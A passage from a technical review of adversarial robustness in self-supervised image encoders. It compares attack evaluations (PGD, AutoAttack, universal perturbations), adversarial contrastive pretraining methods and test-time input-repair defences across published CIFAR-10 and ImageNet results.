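Adding the rotation task to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 44.8% to 50.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. The white-box attack targeted the classification head. Results were the same after 20 and 100 steps, and SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, revealed no further weakness, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

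Still, AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, would probably have lowered both the 50.4% and the baseline's 44.8%, so the gain of 5.6 points may or may not shrink.

Hendrycks and colleagues also added the rotation task to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, but gained only 1.22 points. The combination beat ordinary adversarial training by 7.79 points, so TRADES alone must have beaten it by about 6.6. A better supervised method could apparently provide most of the rotation task's benefit.

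These results don't show that self-supervision is enough without adversarial training, because the comparison under PGD did not include a network trained to predict rotations on clean images only. Such a network did better than a normally trained one on images with fog, blur, noise and other fixed corruptions, averaging 76.9% against 72.3%, but that is a static test.

### Seven encoders under 34 attacks

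Çağatan and colleagues tested the broader claim on encoders with no adversarial training at all. The lead they reported on ImageNet, a loss of 46% of clean accuracy for the best self-supervised encoder against 55% for the supervised network, is an average over 34 attacks of very different strength:

- Fourteen use the model's gradients to compute a new perturbation for each image. They include PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Four of the fourteen were designed to transfer well to other models, which can make them weaker against the model that supplies the gradients.
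- Four query the model for each image and need no gradients. One of these changes a single pixel.
- Sixteen are *universal* attacks, which add one perturbation to every image. The perturbation is fixed across images but not across models, because the attacker computes it from the model under test, for instance by disrupting its internal features.

The one-pixel attack has the same weight as PGD in this average. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent for the supervised network and four of the seven self-supervised encoders. The budgets of 0.25 and 1 appear to be measured on the 0–255 pixel scale, which would make them 1/32 and 1/8 of the usual 8/255.

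| Attack | Supervised | Barlow Twins | MoCoV3 | DINO | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 68.9 |
| One pixel | 73.3 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Single gradient step, budget 0.25 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| PGD, budget 0.25 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| PGD, budget 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of 18 per-image attacks | 31.4 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
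| Average of 16 universal attacks | 38.0 | 40.2 | 47.8 | 41.9 | 38.3 |

At a budget of 1, PGD leaves none of the eight models with more than 1.5% accuracy. The models differ by a practical amount only at a budget of 0.25, where Barlow Twins, MoCoV3, BYOL and VICReg all do better than the supervised network, while DINO, SimCLR and SwAV do clearly worse.

Training without labels therefore doesn't determine how robust an encoder is. MoCoV3 and SimCLR even share the InfoNCE loss. MoCoV1, an earlier contrastive encoder, lost 71% of its accuracy on average, far more than the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement in later versions mainly to extra network layers used during pretraining, though the versions also differ in batch size and image alterations. Architecture also matters. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer of similar size made DINO more robust but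 MoCoV3 less robust.

The PGD results at 0.25 may overstate robustness. Against DINO and SimCLR, a single gradient step did more harm than 20 steps of PGD, which shouldn't happen if PGD is well tuned. Doubling the number of PGD steps didn't help.

Averaging can also raise a model's score when an attack fails. On CIFAR-10 with a linear head, Barlow Twins kept 33.0% accuracy after a single gradient step at a budget of 0.25 but 53.8% at a budget of 1. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The larger step probably went beyond the region where the gradient was useful, as PGD at the same budget left Barlow Twins with 0.02%. Single-step accuracy rose with the budget for all seven self-supervised encoders but fell from 42.8% to 29.7% for the supervised network.

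On CIFAR-10, the supervised network ranks fourth of eight in average accuracy under the 18 per-image attacks. Excluding this one attack moves it to first, with 31.9% against 31.7% for MoCoV3.

### Retraining the encoder narrows the lead

Çağatan and colleagues also moved the encoders to nine other image datasets in two ways. They either froze the encoder and fitted a linear head, or fine-tuned the encoder along with the head. These are average accuracies in percent over the nine datasets:

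| Training on the new dataset | Attacks | Supervised | Range of the seven self-supervised encoders | Number ahead of supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Per-image | 27.5 | 28.2–35.2 | 7 |
| Linear head | Universal | 35.3 | 36.2–46.0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned | Per-image | 46.9 | 42.4–48.7 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | Universal | 48.5 | 47.8–55.0 | 6 |

Clean accuracy is part of the explanation. With a linear head, most of the self-supervised encoders started five or six points ahead of the supervised network, so they had more correct answers to lose. Fine-tuning brought all eight models to between 87% and 89% clean accuracy.

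Fine-tuning also trains every weight on the same labelled images, so it can overwrite whatever made one encoder less sensitive than another. The results for per-image attacks fit this explanation. With a linear head, encoders ranked by relative accuracy drop in much the same order as they did on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.79), but after fine-tuning the correlation was only 0.12. For universal attacks the correlation stayed high, at 0.83 and 0.88, perhaps because these attacks often disrupt basic features that fine-tuning changes little.

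The fine-tuned results need some caution because the supplement prints identical per-image results for five of the fine-tuned datasets, apparently by mistake. These results don't match the averages, so readers can't use them to check whether weak attacks also distort those averages.

Çağatan and colleagues also looked for a cause in the head. They measured how much the class scores changed direction relative to the representation under a single gradient step, and calculated a similar ratio for size. With a linear head, the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated measurements would explain about 29% of the variation among eight models by chance.

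Outside classification, the self-supervised models had little or no advantage in robustness over the supervised model. With a frozen encoder, attacks cut segmentation scores on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, by 73% to 76% for the self-supervised models and 78% for the supervised model. When the task was to detect people, the self-supervised models lost 75% to 85% and the supervised model lost 79%.

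### Attacks on the embedding compared with attacks through the head

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with the same budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The embedding attack tries to increase the distance between the representations of the clean and altered images. This distance is zero at the clean image, which gives the search no direction to follow, so the attack has to start from a randomly altered image.

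They fitted linear heads for three tasks. Classification assigns one label to an image, semantic segmentation labels every pixel, and depth estimation predicts how far away each pixel is. For segmentation and depth, the embedding attack targets the representations of small image patches instead of the single vector that summarises the image. Attacks through the head raise the task's loss. For segmentation, the attack starts with the pixels the model still gets right and gradually gives more weight to the others.

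The segmentation score in the table is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, so 1 is perfect. The depth figure is an error, so higher is worse. The DINOv2 results are for the larger of the two versions tested, and the hardened DINO was trained further to keep its representations stable.

| Task and encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Attack through the head |
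|---|---|---|---|
| Classification on STL10, DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Classification on STL10, DINO | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification on STL10, hardened DINO | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation on Cityscapes, DINOv2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Segmentation on Cityscapes, DINO | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Segmentation on Cityscapes, hardened DINO | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Depth error on NYU-Depth, DINOv2 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |
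| Depth error on NYU-Depth, DINO | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Depth error on NYU-Depth, hardened DINO | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

For the ordinary encoders, both attacks push classification and segmentation scores close to zero, so these results can't show how much stronger one attack is than the other. A smaller attack budget would have separated them. Depth error has no such limit, and there the attack through the head is clearly stronger, raising DINOv2's error by 2.28, compared with 0.83 for the embedding attack.

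The embedding attack can waste its budget on movements that don't affect the head's output. Hardening makes this problem worse, since it trains the encoder against large movements but may leave small ones in a harmful direction. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the embedding attack lowered the hardened encoder's score by only 0.05, while the attack through the head lowered it by 0.33.

An embedding attack can still do more damage if the search through the head fails to find a strong perturbation. On Pascal VOC, the embedding attack reduced both DINOv2 encoders to 0.00, while the segmentation attack reduced them to 0.01. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to run both attacks and keep the worse result for each image.

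### Measuring robustness without labels

If no task exists yet, a tester can't count errors. For this case, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, propose comparing how far an attack moves an image's embedding with the distances between the embeddings of ordinary images. Raw distance isn't enough, because doubling all of an encoder's outputs would double every distance without making the encoder less robust.

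The *universal quantile* is the share of random image pairs whose representations are no further apart than those of a clean image and its attacked version. A value of 0.9 means the attack moved the image's representation at least as far as the distance between the two representations in 90% of random pairs.

*Breakaway risk* is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer to another image than to its own clean version:

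$$P_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat x),f(x'))<d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random images, $d$ is a distance between representations, and $\hat x$ is the allowed version of $x$ whose representation is furthest from $f(x)$.

*Overlap risk* concerns targeted attacks, in which the attacker moves the representation of $x$ towards that of $x'$, and that of $x'$ towards that of $x$. The two overlap if the altered $x'$ is closer to the clean $x$ than the altered $x$ is. The *adversarial margin* is the distance from the clean $x$ to the altered $x'$, minus the distance from the clean $x$ to the altered $x$, divided by the distance between the clean representations. A negative margin means overlap. For example, suppose the clean representations of $x$ and $x'$ lie on a line at 0 and 10. If the attacker can move $x$ to 4 and $x'$ to 3, the margin is $(3-4)/10=-0.1$, so they overlap.

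Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders built on ResNet-50, with attack budgets of about 13/255 and 26/255. No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM, a contrastive encoder, had a breakaway risk 10.5 times that of SimCLRv2, but its overlap risk was 2.7 times lower than MoCoV2's. An attacker could apparently move AMDIM's representations away from their starting points but had trouble moving them to a chosen target.

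PGD only approximates the worst case in these definitions, so a weak search makes an encoder look safer here too. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried to make photographs of cats pass for dogs, and the reverse, using only the encoder. Brief adversarial training of MoCoV2 halved the success rate when the attack ran for five steps. With 50 steps, the success rate was about the same as for the original encoder, although the successful images now had distortions that a person could notice.

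Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe robustness of the representation as a stricter requirement than robustness of a classifier, since it penalises movement of the representation that changes no decision. Low scores on their risk measures still don't guarantee a robust classifier, because the classification head's decision boundary may lie much closer to a clean image than any other image does. To cover attacks that a search might miss, they also compute a gradient-free statistical guarantee on how far random noise moves the representation.

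### One perturbation for tasks the attacker has not seen

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, went further and attacked classifiers without knowing the task, its images or its labels. Their attacker downloads a public encoder, computes a single perturbation using an unrelated set of images, and adds it to every image they attack. The method, AdvEncoder, can also produce a visible patch that covers a small part of the image.

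Simply pushing representations away from their clean values worked poorly for this purpose. Many of them moved around within their own class, and others left it but returned to the right side of the boundary once the user had trained a classifier. AdvEncoder therefore trains a small generator network to produce the perturbation, and its loss has three parts. One is the contrastive loss with its sign reversed:

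$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),f(x))/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),f(x_j))/\tau)}.$$

Lowering one part of the attack's loss makes the altered image less similar to its clean version than to other images $x_j$. Another part changes the image's fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily, and the last keeps the perturbation $\delta$ small. In a plot of SimCLR's representations, the altered images formed their own cluster, away from every clean class, which makes it hard for any later classifier to separate them.

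Zhou and colleagues tested the perturbation on 14 kinds of encoder. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. The first figure in each cell is for a perturbation computed from CIFAR-10 images, and the second is for one computed from ImageNet images.

| Images in the user's task | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | MoCoV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 / 90.5 | 57.1 / 72.2 | 84.8 / 76.4 |
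| STL10 | 45.7 / 85.9 | 30.1 / 58.6 | 55.0 / 43.4 |
| Traffic signs | 87.5 / 97.2 | 69.3 / 92.5 | 80.4 / 83.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.5 / 97.4 | 66.6 / 87.5 | 83.4 / 75.2 |

The attacker did not need the images that the encoder had learned from. Against Barlow Twins and SimCLR, perturbations computed from ImageNet worked better than those computed from the encoder's own training images on all four tasks. The attack uses the same perturbation on every image and ignores the head, but it is still strong because the attacker computed it on the encoder that the classifier uses. The strongest universal attack that Çağatan and colleagues ran likewise left every model with less than 5% accuracy on ImageNet.

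These success rates differ from losses of accuracy because Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as changing the classifier's prediction, whether or not it was correct. If the success rates follow that definition, they include changes from one wrong class to another, which would inflate them most on difficult tasks, such as classifying ImageNet with a small encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10.

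## Contrastive pretraining with adversarial examples, scored by weak and strong attacks

At the usual budget of 8/255, PGD leaves ordinary self-supervised encoders with almost no accuracy. Encoders also pretrained on adversarial examples do far better, and much of that robustness is real. Several papers test these encoders with both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, which allows a direct comparison. How the tester trains the classification head affects the measured robustness about as much as the choice of attack.

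### Adversarial examples without labels

Supervised adversarial training perturbs an image to raise the classification loss, which requires a label. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, raise the contrastive loss instead. Their method, RoCL, takes two randomly altered copies of an image, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$. PGD looks for a small change $\delta$ to the first copy that makes it less similar to the second and more similar to other images in the batch. Training then adjusts the weights so that the change has less effect:

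$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x);\,\theta\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, with budget $\epsilon$. The outer minimization trains the weights $\theta$ of the encoder and the projection network. The formula leaves out the other images in the batch, which the loss depends on. RoCL's full loss also keeps the two clean copies similar.

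The loss used to build the training perturbations also affects robustness. When Kim and colleagues trained an encoder with perturbations that raised the contrastive loss, its accuracy under PGD was 40.3%. Accuracy was 9.3% when they built the perturbations from cosine similarity alone.

### Matching images and recognising classes

The training attack tries to make the encoder mistake one image for another, whereas a later attacker tries to make the head mistake one class for another. Suppose representations lie on a circle, and the head classifies those just below 45 degrees as cats and those just above as dogs. A photo of a cat sits at 40 degrees, and the nearest other image, a dog, sits at 70. If a perturbation moves the cat to 50 degrees, it is still closer to its clean version than to the dog, so the encoder matches it correctly, but the head classifies it as a dog.

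Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, call this a task mismatch and argue that it can reduce robustness even when pretraining and the later task use the same images. Contrastive training also treats images of two different cats as negatives and pushes them apart. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, measured the effect in CIFAR-10 encoders trained without adversarial examples. Images of different classes were on average only 1.19 times as far apart as images of the same class. When the contrastive loss used labels to avoid these false negatives, the ratio was 1.98.

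Training and testing differ in two further ways. RoCL computes its loss on the output of the projection network, and users discard that network before they fit a head. RoCL also perturbs cropped and recoloured copies of an image, while an attacker perturbs the whole image.

### From RoCL to DynACL

Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet-18 encoder and a head trained on clean images. RoCL scored 83.7% on clean images and 40.3% under PGD. Under the same attack, SimCLR scored 0.6% and supervised adversarial training scored 44.5%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered RoCL's score only to 39.7%. Such a small drop would normally suggest that PGD had found most of the errors it could.

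*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced ACL, which sums two contrastive losses, one for a pair of clean copies and one for a pair in which both copies are perturbed. The network processes both pairs with nearly all the same weights, but uses separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics from the training data. Although these layers have few parameters, the choice between the clean and adversarial sets greatly changed accuracy. The frozen encoder with a standard head scored 91.0% on clean images and 0.2% under PGD when it used the clean set, compared with 79.8% and 30.3% when it used the adversarial set.

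Fan and colleagues' method, AdvCL, perturbs the whole image instead of a crop. That change seems to have helped most, since accuracy under PGD was 50.2% with it and 43.5% with perturbed crops. AdvCL also matches each image with a version that keeps only its fine detail. It uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet to cluster the training images, then trains the new encoder to predict each image's cluster under attack. The clusters stand in for class labels and are meant to reduce the task mismatch.

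Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, looked for the cause in the random alterations made to training images. Contrastive learning needs strong alterations, but these make training images unlike test images. By one statistical measure, the gap between training and test images was six times as large as with the milder alterations used in supervised adversarial training. Crops from two different classes can also be identical, for instance when both are entirely black, so no encoder can separate them.

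Their method, DynACL, therefore starts with strong alterations and weakens them during training:

$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T}.$$

Here $s$ is the strength at epoch $t$, $T$ is the total number of epochs, and $K=50$. With 1,000 epochs, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The weight on the adversarial loss increases as the alterations weaken. DynACL++ adds a short second stage of adversarial training on cluster labels from its own encoder.

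### What AutoAttack takes away

All results below use CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 encoder, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a linear head trained on clean images. "First PGD" is the score from the paper that introduced the method. The next three columns come from a single test by the researchers named. Asterisks mark methods that use something the others lack, which is an ImageNet encoder for AdvCL and a second training stage for DynACL++.

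| Pretraining | Tested by | First PGD | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Points lost, PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | Fan and colleagues | – | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 | 2.18 |
| RoCL | Fan and colleagues | 40.27 | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 | 11.16 |
| ACL | Fan and colleagues | 30.31 | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 3.74 |
| AdvCL* | Fan and colleagues | 50.45 | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 7.88 |
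| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 30.31 | 79.32 | 40.44 | 37.62 | 2.82 |
| DynACL | Luo and colleagues | 48.40 | 77.41 | 48.40 | 45.04 | 3.36 |
| DynACL++* | Luo and colleagues | 49.21 | 79.81 | 49.21 | 46.46 | 2.75 |

AdvCL leads supervised adversarial training by 6.05 points under PGD but by only 0.35 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the lead falls from 4.26 points to 0.25. DynACL's lead over ACL shrinks much less, from 7.96 points to 7.42.

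The four models in Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test rank in the same order under PGD and AutoAttack. Adding DynACL to the comparison changes this. AdvCL leads DynACL by 2.05 points under PGD but trails it by 2.47 under AutoAttack, though these scores come from different laboratories. The order also changed in one of Fan and colleagues' own tests, where encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-100 and heads were trained on STL-10. AdvCL led ACL by 4.03 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.89 under AutoAttack.

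The AdvCL paper checked for masked gradients by running PGD with more steps and larger budgets, and AdvCL stayed ahead of its rivals throughout. Extra steps had also barely affected RoCL's accuracy. AutoAttack still lowered one model's accuracy by 8 points and the other's by 11, so running PGD for longer was a poor substitute for trying a different attack. Cross-entropy may have been an unsuitable loss for attacking these models. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four components would help to settle this. If its PGD with the DLR loss found the errors that the earlier PGD runs missed, the loss was probably the cause. Errors that only the gradient-free Square Attack could find would suggest masked gradients instead.

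It is uncertain exactly how much accuracy RoCL loses when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Gupta and colleagues report 43.6% under PGD and 40.8% under AutoAttack, a difference of only 2.8 points. Luo and colleagues measured 26.1% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, close to the 28.4% in the table. Gupta and colleagues' clean and PGD scores match those that Kim and colleagues gave for the larger ResNet-50, which may explain part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.

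Gupta and colleagues also removed likely false negatives from RoCL's and ACL's training. This raised RoCL's accuracy by 2.3 points under both PGD and AutoAttack, and ACL's by 1.3 points under PGD and 1.5 under AutoAttack, so neither gain was smaller under AutoAttack.

The table is consistent with gains from adversarial training shrinking under stronger attacks, if the gains are measured against an encoder that has had no adversarial training. Such encoders scored 0.0% under both attacks in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Under AutoAttack, RoCL kept 72% of its PGD accuracy, AdvCL kept 84%, and ACL and both versions of DynACL kept between 91% and 94%. Gains from masked gradients would be expected to vanish under a stronger attack. AdvCL's lead over another adversarially trained model disappeared almost completely, but that doesn't prove the lead came from masking.

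New attacks completely broke six of the seven image defences from 2018 that relied on masked gradients. The closest case in contrastive pretraining is an optional addition to RoCL that averages the encoder's features over random alterations of the input. With this addition, RoCL kept 66.9% accuracy against perturbations computed on another model, 0.1 points more than without it. Under EOT, an attack that averages gradients over the same kind of randomness, it kept 33.2%. That is well above zero but below plain RoCL's 40.3% under ordinary PGD, so the averaging was not shown to help against an adaptive attacker.

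### The head can matter as much as the attack

ACL's row shows higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, the weaker attack. Jiang and colleagues measured 30.3% under PGD, while later testers measured 37.6% and 39.1% under AutoAttack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues downloaded ACL's published weights, fitted new heads to them, and got 37.4% under AutoAttack in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023). A stronger attack can't raise accuracy, so the most likely explanation is that the groups trained their heads differently.

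The head sets how much each feature counts. In the toy model from earlier, the encoder is $h=(x_1+2x_2,\;2x_3)$, the head's weights are 0.5 and 2, and changing one coordinate by 0.75 is enough to fool the model. With the same encoder but head weights of 1 and 0.5, the attacker would need a change of 1.25. A head trained on adversarial images can learn to rely less on features that an attacker moves easily. In Jiang and colleagues' test, such a head raised ACL's accuracy under PGD from 30.3% to 44.2% but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

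A third option is to fine-tune the whole network on labelled adversarial images. Luo and colleagues compared all three under AutoAttack:

| Pretraining | Standard head | Adversarially trained head | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 |
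| DynACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |

RoCL gains 18.9 points from full fine-tuning, more than it lost under AutoAttack in the earlier table. The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 20.3 points to 5.5. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with the published weights, where DynACL led ACL by 7.7 points with a standard head and by 1.1 after full fine-tuning. Their scores varied by only about 0.1 points when they repeated the fine-tuning three times, but that doesn't measure variation between pretraining runs.

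Full fine-tuning is a legitimate way to use an encoder, but it is a less direct test of the pretraining. Jiang and colleagues' headline result for ACL was 52.8% accuracy under PGD after full fine-tuning. The same procedure reached 49.4% from random weights and 50.0% from ordinary SimCLR. ACL's adversarial pretraining therefore contributed about three points, and labelled adversarial training supplied most of the rest.

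Those smaller leads also held up better under AutoAttack. In Fan and colleagues' tests after full fine-tuning, AdvCL led the supervised network by 2.88 points under PGD and 3.58 under AutoAttack, while ACL's lead grew slightly, from 2.93 to 3.08. This may be because every network finished training on the same kind of labelled attack, so PGD suited them all about equally well.

Fine-tuning more of a model doesn't always make it more robust. On STL-10, Xu and colleagues measured DynACL's accuracy under AutoAttack at 47.7% with an adversarially trained head and 45.6% after fine-tuning the whole network.

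### Newer methods and the supervised rival

DynACL++ was the first of these methods to beat plain supervised adversarial training with a frozen encoder, with a robust accuracy of 46.46% compared with 46.23%, but its clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Xu and colleagues then added a term to DynACL that makes the relation between clean and attacked images depend less on the random alterations. The term raised clean accuracy with a standard head by 2.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 points.

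Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, tried to narrow the remaining gap by splitting the training in two, as the earlier DecoupledACL had done. An ordinary encoder first learns from clean images. A second encoder then learns to give attacked images the features that the first gives to clean ones. Their version, DAQ-SDP, adds more varied alterations, each kind with its own batch normalisation, and also perturbs the second encoder's weights during training. These are the results for ResNet-18 with a standard head:

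| Method | PGD | AutoAttack | Points lost, PGD to AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQ-SDP | 55.15 | 45.12 | 10.03 | 81.76 |
| DecoupledACL | 53.95 | 45.31 | 8.64 | 80.17 |
| TARO | 52.44 | 43.99 | 8.45 | 82.86 |
| DynACL with Xu and colleagues' term | 49.12 | 45.17 | 3.95 | 78.08 |

DAQ-SDP scores 6 points higher than the improved DynACL under PGD, but the two are level under AutoAttack. The top three AutoAttack scores differ by less than 0.35 points, the largest variation Zhang and colleagues report between their own runs. DAQ-SDP still has higher clean accuracy than DynACL or DecoupledACL.

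The method did better on larger networks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 is too small to benefit from the added variety. On ResNet-34, it ranked first under both attacks, but its lead over the improved DynACL fell from 7.50 points under PGD to 1.61 under AutoAttack, and its lead over DecoupledACL fell from 1.71 to 1.23. The experiments that measure each part's contribution use only PGD. On CIFAR-100, the varied alterations added 1.4 points under PGD, and a gain of that size could easily disappear under AutoAttack.

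*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2025) sets a supervised target of 55.54% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18. This target is harder to match than a score from plain adversarial training because it comes from work on training with images from generative models. The best earlier self-supervised score the paper lists is 50.60%, after full fine-tuning.

3SAT trains the encoder to match each original image with a perturbed version of it, alongside ordinary self-supervised learning on altered copies. The original and perturbed images are so alike that the encoder can match them without learning anything useful, and early attempts collapsed. 3SAT therefore raises the weight of the adversarial part gradually from zero. It computes one perturbation per image instead of two, so pretraining took 14.3 hours, compared with 29.4 for DynACL.

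Under AutoAttack, 3SAT scored 49.73% with a standard head, 54.81% with an adversarially trained head and 66.79% after full fine-tuning. Only the last score beats the supervised target, and it depends on adversarially training every weight with labelled data. Fang and colleagues conclude that self-supervised adversarial training is the better route to robustness, but the result supporting this combines it with supervised adversarial training.

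The 66.79% is also much higher than any other result in this literature. Full fine-tuning brought Luo and colleagues' other encoders to between 45% and 51%, regardless of how much they had differed before. Although full fine-tuning normally narrows the differences between encoders, it widened 3SAT's lead over DynACL++ from 3.3 points with a standard head to 16.5. 3SAT's clean accuracy also rose, to 93.6%, compared with about 82% for the other encoders.

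Fang and colleagues ran these tests themselves and report only AutoAttack scores. Most of the scores they list for other methods match those in earlier papers, which suggests they copied them instead of fine-tuning those encoders with their own code. Their figure of 8.72% for RoCL with an adversarially trained head looks like a misprint, since Luo and colleagues measured 29.69%.

The 3SAT code is public, so an outside tester could use it to fine-tune DynACL and an ordinary SimCLR encoder, then attack all three networks. If DynACL and SimCLR also rose far above 50%, the cause would be the fine-tuning, not 3SAT's pretraining. If only 3SAT did, the next step would be an attack designed for that network.

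## Test-time defences that repair the input with a self-supervised objective

Adversarial pretraining changes an encoder's weights before anyone uses it. A test-time defence can instead leave the weights alone and repair each image as it arrives. An attack that pushes an image towards the wrong class tends to worsen its score on self-supervised tasks too, such as matching two altered copies of the image. The defence doesn't know the right class, but it can compute that score without labels. It looks for a small change that restores the score and gives the repaired image to the classifier:

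$$R(x)=x+\delta^*,\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_d}L_{\text{self}}(x+\delta).$$

$L_{\text{self}}$ is the self-supervised loss and $\epsilon_d$ limits the size of the repair. The search is usually PGD, run by the defender.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each input, including two well-known ones that repair the input with a self-supervised objective. All nine were less robust than their inventors had reported, and on CIFAR-10 none improved a classifier that was already adversarially trained.

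### Two repairs and the attacks behind their scores

SOAP, which Shi, Holtz and Mishne published in 2021, trains a classifier on a self-supervised task alongside classification, so that both tasks rely on the same features. In its best version for CIFAR-10, the task is to give consistent predictions for two altered copies of an image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$L_{\text{self}}(x)=\|f(a_1(x))-f(a_2(x))\|_2 .$$

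At test time, SOAP takes five PGD steps to lower this loss for each of eleven values of $\epsilon_d$, then classifies the repaired image with the lowest loss. Its reported accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 51.0%, measured against a transfer attack that took a single gradient step computed on the classifier without the repair. In SOAP's original tests, single-step attacks often lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which Croce and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

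Mao, Chiquier and colleagues designed their 2021 repair for existing trained classifiers. They add a small contrastive network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input. For each new image, the defence makes two or four altered copies and computes a contrastive loss, with copies of other images as negatives. It then adjusts the image with 40 PGD steps to lower that loss, and the original classifier labels the result.

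When built on an adversarially trained classifier, this defence kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 64.6% under 50-step PGD and 63.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, all at 8/255. The attacks were again computed on the classifier alone. AutoAttack looks like the weakest of the three because, by default, it returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. Most of the images the defence received from it were therefore clean.

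### Why the repair upsets the attacker's gradient

An attacker who includes the repair needs the gradient of the classification loss at $f(R(x))$, and $R$ is itself an optimisation. If the repair uses plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$, starting at $x_0=x$ and ending at $x_T$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0}=(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_1)(I-\alpha H_0),$$

where $H_t$ holds the second derivatives of the self-supervised loss at step $t$. In a direction where every factor is 0.5, 40 steps shrink the gradient about a trillion times. Where every factor is −2, they enlarge it by about as much.

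PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient. The sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere, so when an attacker backpropagates through the repair, the product of the steps' Jacobians is the identity. The attacker then gets the classifier's gradient at the repaired image, as if the repair had added a fixed pattern. This gradient is usable, but it doesn't account for how the repair will respond to the next change in the input.

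Random alterations add noise to the gradient, and a repair with dozens of steps makes each attack step slow to compute. Neither removes the images that fool the complete system, and the attacker can still search for them with a differentiable substitute for the repair (BPDA) and gradients averaged over the random alterations (EOT).

A misclassified image can have a low self-supervised loss because the loss doesn't depend on the true class. Suppose SOAP's classifier has two classes and gives both copies of an image a 90% probability of belonging to the wrong one. The loss is zero, so the repair has nothing to correct. If the classifier instead gives the right class 90% on one copy and 80% on the other, the loss is 0.14. An attacker who includes the repair in the search can look for mistakes that are consistent across copies, while one who ignores the repair finds them only by luck.

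### How much robustness the repairs added

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes ADP, a 2021 defence by Yoon, Hwang and Lee that cleans images with a denoising network trained without class labels. The last column compares the time per prediction with that of the classifier alone.

| Defence | Reported | Attack by Croce and colleagues | Same classifier, no repair | Time |
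|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
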